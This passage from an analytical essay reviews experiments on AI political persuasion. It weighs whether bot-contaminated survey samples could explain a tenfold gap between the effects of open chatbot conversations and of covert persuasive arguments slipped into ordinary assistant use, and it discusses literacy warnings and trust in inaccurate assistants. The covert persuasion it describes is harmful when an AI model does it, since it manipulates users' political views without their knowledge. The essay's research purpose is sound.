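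Contamination by automated accounts can't easily explain the tenfold gap. Accounts that ignored every argument would shrink both effects by the same proportion, so the gap would still be tenfold. To create the gap, the accounts would have to respond to the open conversation but not to the covert arguments.

The open conversation had an effect of about 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, and the covert arguments had an effect of about 0.05. Suppose 5% of the accounts were programs that moved from one end of the scale to the other after the open conversation and otherwise never moved. Among people, the open conversation would still have had nearly six times the effect of the covert arguments. Such programs would have to make up 11% of the accounts to explain the whole difference between the two effects, or 22% if they moved only half the length of the scale. Both figures are far above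 the published counts of agents on most survey panels, although nobody has made a similar count among voters recruited by e-mail.

The sample made less difference than the setting. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues tested an open conversation about basic income on 1,000 Prolific participants. It moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the voters. Automated participants on Prolific that tend to agree could account for some of this difference. But the voters had been answering questions about the policy for weeks, which may have made their views firmer.

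Another comparison suggests that the Prolific results aren't badly inflated. The open conversation moved the voters by about 12% of the scale, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study moved Prolific participants by about 13%. The countries, subjects and models differed, so the close match is partly luck.

Small changes to a staged conversation can affect measured persuasion more than a modest share of automated participants would. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%. Automated accounts that never changed their answers would have to make up nearly half of a sample to have the same effect. Orchinik and Rand rejected 13% of their recruits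 in one experiment and 9% in the other for failing attention and bot checks, and some of those were probably careless people.

This result is also relevant to the eight-week study, whose consent form told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. If that notice reduced persuasion as much as the warning did, covert arguments might have twice the effect on people who suspect nothing, though at 0.07 standard deviations the effect would still be small.

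Familiarity with an assistant could make ordinary use either safer or more dangerous than a staged test, depending on whether people learn when to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. People can seldom check political arguments against a known right answer, so months of use may do little to protect them from a misleading assistant.

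The tenfold gap also depends on when the researchers measured each effect. They surveyed participants as soon as the open conversation ended, but often days or weeks after the last covert argument. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. These participants weren't a random group, so recency may not fully explain the larger effect.

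In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months. If the effect of the open conversation about a basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, close to that of the covert arguments. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how quickly the effect faded, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The gap between the open and covert effects is therefore good evidence about what people think just after a conversation, but much weaker evidence about how they will vote months later.

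### The effect that a few accounts could create

All this favours testing in realistic settings, but such tests tend to produce small effects, and the worst-case bounds showed that contamination can distort small effects most easily. In the covert group, 1,154 accounts completed the final survey. If 14 of them, just over 1%, had moved from one end of the five-point scale to the other, they could have produced the whole shift of 0.05 points. This could happen if the same agents held the chats, kept a record of what the assistant had told them, and answered the surveys. To produce the open conversation's effect, about 63 of the 514 accounts that took that survey, or 12%, would have had to move as far.

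Hiding a large effect would be much harder. If covert arguments were as powerful as the open conversation, about 90% of the accounts would have to be unresponsive to bring the measured effect down to 0.034, and a sample like that would hardly have responded to the open conversation either. Even a true effect of 0.1 would shrink to 0.034 only if two-thirds of the accounts were unresponsive. Fewer accounts would be enough if they moved away from whatever the assistant argued, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

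Contamination therefore threatens the claim that covert persuasion works at all more than the claim that it is weak. The evidence that it works was already thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect reaches zero and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect. The lasting effect found by Hackenburg and colleagues is also fragile, because 2% of accounts moving the full length of the scale could produce 1.9 points. But those accounts would have had to keep their new position for months, which is unlikely for a program that answers each survey afresh.

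Velez and colleagues point out that even a shift this small could matter in a close election, so it is worth finding out whether it is real. Their design makes this easier than it would have been in the Zurich experiment, where researchers knew the people they tried to persuade only by their Reddit accounts. Because participants used the assistant for four weeks before random assignment, researchers could search those early chats for signs of automation, such as conversations that start seconds apart, and exclude suspicious accounts without biasing the comparison between groups. They could also invite 200 randomly chosen participants to individual five-minute video calls, which would take about 17 hours in total.
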